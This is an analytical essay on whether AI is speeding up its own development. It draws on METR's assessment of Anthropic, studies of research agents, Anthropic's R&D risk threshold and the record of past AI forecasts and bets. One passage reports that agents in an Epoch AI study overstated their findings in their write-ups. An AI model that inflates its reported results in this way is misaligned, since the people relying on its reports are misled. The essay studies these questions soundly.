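Eight times as much code then yields about 2.8 times as much research. The bottleneck calculation allows at most a twofold speed-up, because half the work is unchanged. The results differ because that calculation assumes every project needs a fixed mix of code and other work. If that were strictly true, Anthropic's researchers could not have used more than twice as much code, however quickly AI wrote it. Kwa infers that code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run.

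The extra code may also be less valuable than the old. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is inflated by the same factor, the true increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate falls to roughly two. People also use AI to make tools they don't much need and would never have written by hand. Self-reports are no more reliable, since the programmers in that trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

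Even if he is right, progress will speed up by less than 2.5 times, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula in which the pace of progress is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. On this formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up progress by 1.8 times, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double it. In March 2026, the median respondent in Anthropic's survey of its own staff reported being four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI was as useful as if everyone did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The piece considered this very unlikely, but would have predicted AGI much sooner if it were true.

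One reason for doubt is that the work still depends on human attention, which AI has not sped up. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that a paper by Anthropic's researchers found the company's AI agents spend more time waiting for a person's input than working.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Lines of code measure effort, but the date of AGI depends on whether the models improve faster. METR examined this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures.

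METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models using the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judged that progress was "about twice" as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

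METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. The 1.6 is close to the 1.8 that Kwa calculated from quite different data, though two estimates this rough could easily agree by chance.

The finding has two large limits. It concerns well-specified tasks, the kind developers can score and train on, and METR says its link to broader ability is uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

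METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The pace had roughly doubled, mostly but not entirely because of AI, while people still made the main decisions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the expectation that the loop will stall soon.

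A small experiment points the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison doesn't rely on self-reports, but it covers a single task with a clear score, and the paper calls it a pilot.

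### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company reaches if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In April 2026 it said that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. In August it reported that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less definite in a fuller August report that it showed to METR but did not publish. The report's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*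 (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, though by the company that knows most about its own models, and it adds little to METR's evidence about what has already happened. Google has made no such statement about its models. FutureSearch notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached".

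### Can agents do a whole research project?

If people must still choose the questions and judge the answers, their pace limits how much AI can speed up AI research. Two studies in 2026 tested whether AI agents could do those tasks too.

Epoch AI asked agents to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best result, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, even though the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their findings in their write-ups, which would be a serious problem for a company that relied on them.

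This is a hard test. Epoch chose the published method after it had succeeded, and most human researchers given the same assignment would not have reinvented it either. Fable 5's score is also difficult to interpret because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a fairer standard. They had AI agents write papers answering the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6.

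They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

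The agents did badly at deciding what to do when those ideas failed. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to build its detector, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers rejected nearly every draft, often for faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions, although it spent its budget too fast.

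Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores this low.

It is less clear how long the failures will last. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use their judgments to train agents to do better research, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. They also cite an Epoch experiment in which leading models did not get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. *AI can now learn from practice almost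 as much as humans*, by Ou, has since found that three newer models improve substantially over ten games.

The results of METR and of Kirgis and colleagues are compatible. Agents that cannot conduct an original study can still help a company improve its models twice as fast if much of its work consists of raising scores on well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they do not know how much leading AI development depends on open-ended research. If it depends very little on such research, their findings are weaker evidence about the speed of the loop than about the kinds of ability it will produce.

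### From delegated tasks to an explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which included a chart of how much of its research AI performs. Some readers took the chart as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, replied on Substack that they were treating six different things as one: delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

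An engineer who gives a task to an AI agent and checks the result has only delegated it. A company has automated the task when nobody needs to check the result, and has automated the process when AI also decides which tasks to do and how they fit together. Even then, progress may not speed up if something else was holding it back.

Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same path as software, his main precedent. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that researchers who all consult the same models may end up with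 the same ideas. He does not rely on his own team's study of agents' failures, because developers might soon overcome those failures.

METR's assessment, published less than two months later, weakens one step in this argument. Delegation does seem to have sped up progress at Anthropic, at least on benchmarks. Narayanan can answer that benchmark scores are not true progress, and that true progress, as he says, becomes clear only in retrospect. He may be right, but this also means that no current measurement could prove him wrong.

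His later links hold up better. The highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, stood at 0%. He predicts that even if AI did every task that anyone can specify, people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He thinks this human bottleneck is desirable because it keeps people in control. He suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops rather than the amount of computing power a company uses. OpenAI has likewise said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. If companies keep to this, some of the unchanged share will remain by choice. But a company that removed its human checks would move faster than its rivals, so the choice may be hard to sustain.

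### Where the two sides now differ

The philosopher Dan Williams sympathises with the sceptics but thinks they have conceded more than they realise. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the opposing view into three claims: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each claim is partly about where AI is heading and partly about speed and scale.

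For the second claim, Williams cites Paul Christiano's November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, has never rested his case on a sudden jump. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a slightly worse AI would come before any extremely capable one and would already have large effects. He therefore predicted that the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one year. Growth would rise smoothly, but doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

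This is a problem for Narayanan, who mostly argues against discontinuities. He says that automating the last few tasks "won't be a phase change", and that no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Christiano could agree with both statements. In the table of imaginary models, the version in which people do a fifth of the work has no sudden change, yet six years of progress still take less than three. To defend a distant date, a sceptic has to argue that people will still have to do much of the work, or that new ideas get harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

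Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not assume that human abilities are beyond machines, but he starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and change more gradual than the other side expects. Because none of these arguments is conclusive, he says, sceptics must allow for being wrong, and societies should take that possibility into account.

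People who expect AGI in 2029 and people who expect it in 2070 agree on the direction, so that agreement settles less than Williams's title suggests. They disagree about speed, which even a modest loop affects. The expert panel's answers from spring 2026 imply even odds of AGI by about 2057, some 31 years away. If the experts assumed the old pace of progress, and that pace doubled and stayed doubled for every kind of desk work, the date would move to about 2042. Both conditions are doubtful, because the experts may already have allowed for some acceleration and METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks. Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 could help settle the matter. If the pace were still about twice the old one despite much better models, Narayanan's human bottleneck would be the likely reason. A pace four or five times the old one would be very hard to reconcile with a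 wait of several decades.

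## Whose forecasts have held up, and do interests explain the errors?

A repeat of METR's assessment in 2027 may show how much AI speeds up its own development, but many older forecasts about AI can already be checked. Both people who expected fast progress and people who doubted it have made bad forecasts.

### Due in 1985, then in 2025

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 the leading commercial AI programs were still applying hand-written rules to one narrow subject each. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

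Elon Musk has made the best-known recent forecasts of this kind. In 2022 he expected AGI by 2029, and he did not take the bet that Wadhwa and Marcus offered him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). In April 2024 he moved the date up, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

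Musk never defined "smarter", but his forecast failed on any ordinary reading. At the end of 2025 the best models succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old forecast with a later date. The new forecast is slightly narrower, since it leaves out physical work. Musk's 2022 forecast is still open and has held up best of the three.

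However, rejecting such forecasts takes little skill. Suppose AGI arrives in the middle of 2040, and every New Year from 2026 a sceptic announces that it will not arrive within two years. The sceptic will be right 13 times and wrong twice, without having any idea of the date. Marcus was right about 2025, but this is weak evidence that he is right about 2035.

### A prize problem, years early

Experts have also greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the institute published these figures in November 2025.

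In their written reasons, the experts who gave high probabilities most often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Most of the experts who gave low probabilities did not mention this, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One preferred to trust the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. He had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

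DeepMind missed Hassabis's year-and-a-half deadline. As of 26 August 2026, its partner Javier Gómez-Serrano had found singularities only in related equations (Brown University, 2026). OpenAI solved the problem two weeks later, about two months after the deadline. Although Hassabis had an obvious interest in the answer, his forecast was much closer than those of most of the panel.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's skepticism held up even worse. In the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he joked that anyone who believed the hype would expect AI to be "proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026". AI proved the hypothesis in November of that year.

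One surprise cannot show that a probability was wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The wording of a question also matters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) counts a solution only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the result. At one point its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. The 2026 proofs clearly meet the panel's condition, which allows human help, but may not meet Metaculus' conditions.

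### Four more surprises

A longer run of results makes bad luck a less likely explanation for forecasting errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

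| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models caused all four results, so it is fairer to count each group's errors as one large mistake about language models, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger. Treating the results as independent would exaggerate their errors, because it would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'.

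The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So although they underestimated software, they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

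The institute's newer panel repeated the mistake. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its experts forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the five-year forecast failed because one model solved five of them. The reader added that four earlier models had solved one problem each and, together, three different problems. AI's abilities had therefore improved less than the best score suggested, but the improvement still came years ahead of the forecast.

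### The forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Respondents to the survey that closed in January 2025, most of whom expected human-level AI soon, also forecast benchmark results, revenue and public opinion for specific dates. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
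|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
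| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI judges that the benchmark forecasts were mostly right. That is a little generous, since the median forecast was at least 12 points too low on two of the five benchmarks. But forecasting a rise from 2% to 40% almost exactly is impressive.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, even though these respondents expected more from AI than almost anyone. This was partly because the starting figure was outdated. The true revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. But even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result. The respondents also overestimated the rise in public concern, which was slight.

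In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast somewhat lower benchmark scores than those who expected it sooner, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. This weakens the case for 2030 that the paper infers from the benchmark results. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by then, and their score forecasts were about right, so "naively" the world is on track for that date.

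The survey therefore could not show which group was right about AGI. Epoch AI explains why by comparing two forecasters. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. They disagree less about future benchmark scores than about how much those scores mean. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

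### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If the bet were for profit, Brundage would need to be more than 91% sure of winning to accept those odds. But each has promised to donate his sum whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity. In an early reading of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance.

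Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, meaning about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day and announced the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, so his count was soon out of date. No judges have ruled on any task, and the verdicts below are estimates.

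| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Likely verdict now |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain its plot and know when to laugh | No decisive test; models released in mid-2026 made odd visual mistakes | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Models can take in several novels at once | Probably feasible |
| Write obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality, with no obvious inventions | Search tools help, but models still invent details | Unclear |
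| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Full marks on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and simple | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Software can check that a case exists, but only lawyers can judge the argument | Possible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | About 50% success on software tasks that take a person a week | Not shown |
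| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No accepted example | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No accepted example | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | The Navier–Stokes proof | Arguable |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Several famous proofs in Lean | Probably feasible |

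Marcus's "approximately zero" is hardest to defend for the task about proofs, where AI has come furthest. He and Brundage softened the task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. A system now has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics, and every paper relies on results that are in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of converting all 20, and it would need a 96.6% success rate for an even chance. Nobody seems to have run this test, but the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis drew on decades of number theory, which should make it far harder than a typical paper in the test.

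His doubts about the programming task are better founded. The Riemann proof is, in a sense, a very long piece of bug-free code, but experts had stated exactly what it had to prove. A shop owner who wants a booking system cannot specify it that exactly, and no checker can confirm that the program does what the owner meant. Requiring the code to be bug-free also sets a severe standard. A programmer who averaged one bug per 10,000 lines would be exceptionally careful, yet only about 37% of their 10,000-line programs would have no bugs.

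The Navier–Stokes proof might count as a discovery of Nobel calibre, though there is no Nobel prize for mathematics. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The judges could consider that little human involvement if they accept OpenAI's account of where the method came from. But the computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, ten times the bet's rough limit. To meet that limit, the same work would have to become much cheaper by the end of 2027.

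A generous judge might pass AI on seven of the ten tasks today: films, novels, biographies, games, briefs, discoveries and proofs. Brundage would still need one of the remaining three, which are flawless code, prize-worthy books and prize-worthy screenplays. Marcus is therefore probably ahead, with about 13 months to go. A win for him would not show that AGI is far away, since a system could do every desk job well without ever writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay.

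### Who gains from which forecast

Marcus attributes Musk's errors to self-interest, arguing that his forecasts miss in a direction that helps his companies' share prices and that journalists rarely challenge them. Other heads of AI companies also benefit from short timelines, because a company that spends heavily before it makes a profit needs investors who expect returns soon. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

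Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to a very profitable company, has been more cautious. In August 2025 he said general AI was five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. Kantrowitz (2025) notes in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* that Hassabis has also criticised people who exaggerate AI for business reasons.

Skeptics can also have a stake in their forecasts. Yann LeCun's company raised about $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models. Arvind Krishna doubts that today's technology will reach AGI, and he runs IBM, which sells businesses more modest kinds of AI. Marcus criticizes the industry in books and a popular newsletter, and he would lose some of his standing if AGI arrived next year. He rebuts Musk on humanoid robots by quoting Rodney Brooks, with whom he founded a robotics company in 2019.

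These interests explain the errors only in part. Simon was a professor with no AI company to promote, and he was off by decades. The superforecasters had no obvious stake in slow progress, yet they underestimated AI more than the experts did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20, and industry staff did not systematically expect faster progress than the others. This result counts against the idea that everyone paid by the industry exaggerates, although the groups were so small that modest differences could have gone undetected, and staff answering a survey have less reason to impress investors than a chief executive speaking in public.

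### How much to discount a claim

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker gains from making it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is three years away, and then hears the head of a laboratory announce that it is. Suppose also that the executive would say so 90% of the time if it were true and, because the claim helps to raise money, 60% of the time if it were false. The listener should then raise that estimate to 27%. If the executive had nothing to gain and would make a false announcement only 10% of the time, the listener should raise it to 69%.

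So an executive's motive for saying AGI is near removes most of the statement's value as evidence, but it does not make the statement evidence that AGI is distant. Statements against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, such as the warning by OpenAI's chief scientist that no laboratory could safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

A forecaster's interests are a reason to discount a claim only when the listener has to take the forecaster's word for it. Anyone can check Krishna's sums about the cost of data centres, and what IBM sells has no bearing on whether they are right. Anyone can also check METR's task lengths and LeCun's formula for compounding errors, which fails because it ignores repairs, not because LeCun has a company.

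### What insiders can see

Laboratory heads have the strongest motives to exaggerate, but they also know things that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof using a model that was not public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). On 1 September 2026, *Time*'s interviewer quoted Altman as saying that a year earlier he had not expected a short-term path to superintelligence, but now thought it might happen. Marcus listed this among Altman's "whoppers". Within a week, OpenAI had released Astra and announced the proof. Neither is superintelligence, but Altman plausibly had evidence for changing his mind that Marcus could not have seen.

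This advantage probably fades quickly. A laboratory's staff know how its unreleased models perform, which helps them predict the next year or so, but is much less useful for predicting 2035 or what other organisations will do. Hassabis was nearly right about a mathematical problem that his own team was working on. Amodei did worse when he predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, a forecast that one member of the expert panel later called "a fantastic dud".

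By the summer of 2026, AI was writing nearly all the code for many teams, though not for every programmer. Amodei's date was wrong, probably by a year or two. An investor could lose a fortune on an error of that size, but it is small in an argument about whether something is decades away.

### Which claims each side gets wrong

People who expect AGI soon have forecast most accurately when a computer can check the results, and least accurately when other people or physical machines also had to change, as with driverless cars, household robots, radiologists' jobs and public alarm. Predictions that machines would do "any work" or outthink anyone by a given date have failed whenever that date has passed. The AI Futures Project's revisions of *AI 2027* show a smaller error in the same direction, since events in 2025 moved at about two thirds of the scenario's pace.

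Doubters have made roughly the opposite errors to enthusiasts. Brooks's date-specific predictions about robots have held up well, and so have warnings that firms would adopt AI slowly, but sceptical forecasts about proofs, programming and exams have often been wrong by years. Revenue is an exception, because even enthusiasts underestimated it.

The record is also biased against the doubters, because many of their central claims are harder to score than benchmarks. The claim that language models lack something essential, for example, comes with no deadline, and its defenders can reinterpret whatever happens. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, a researcher who has long favoured combining neural networks with symbolic logic treats the recent proofs as support for that view, since the systems behind them use symbolic tools. That position is reasonable, but the researcher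 also admits to having been surprised by how far language models got without such tools, which is the only failed expectation here.

Some newer bets concern the kind of claim that enthusiasts usually get wrong. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records one agreed in August between a group including the philosopher William MacAskill and another including the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, recovering from a recession isn't enough. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it needs only a 20% chance of such growth to break even. People may therefore bet on explosive growth while still thinking it unlikely.
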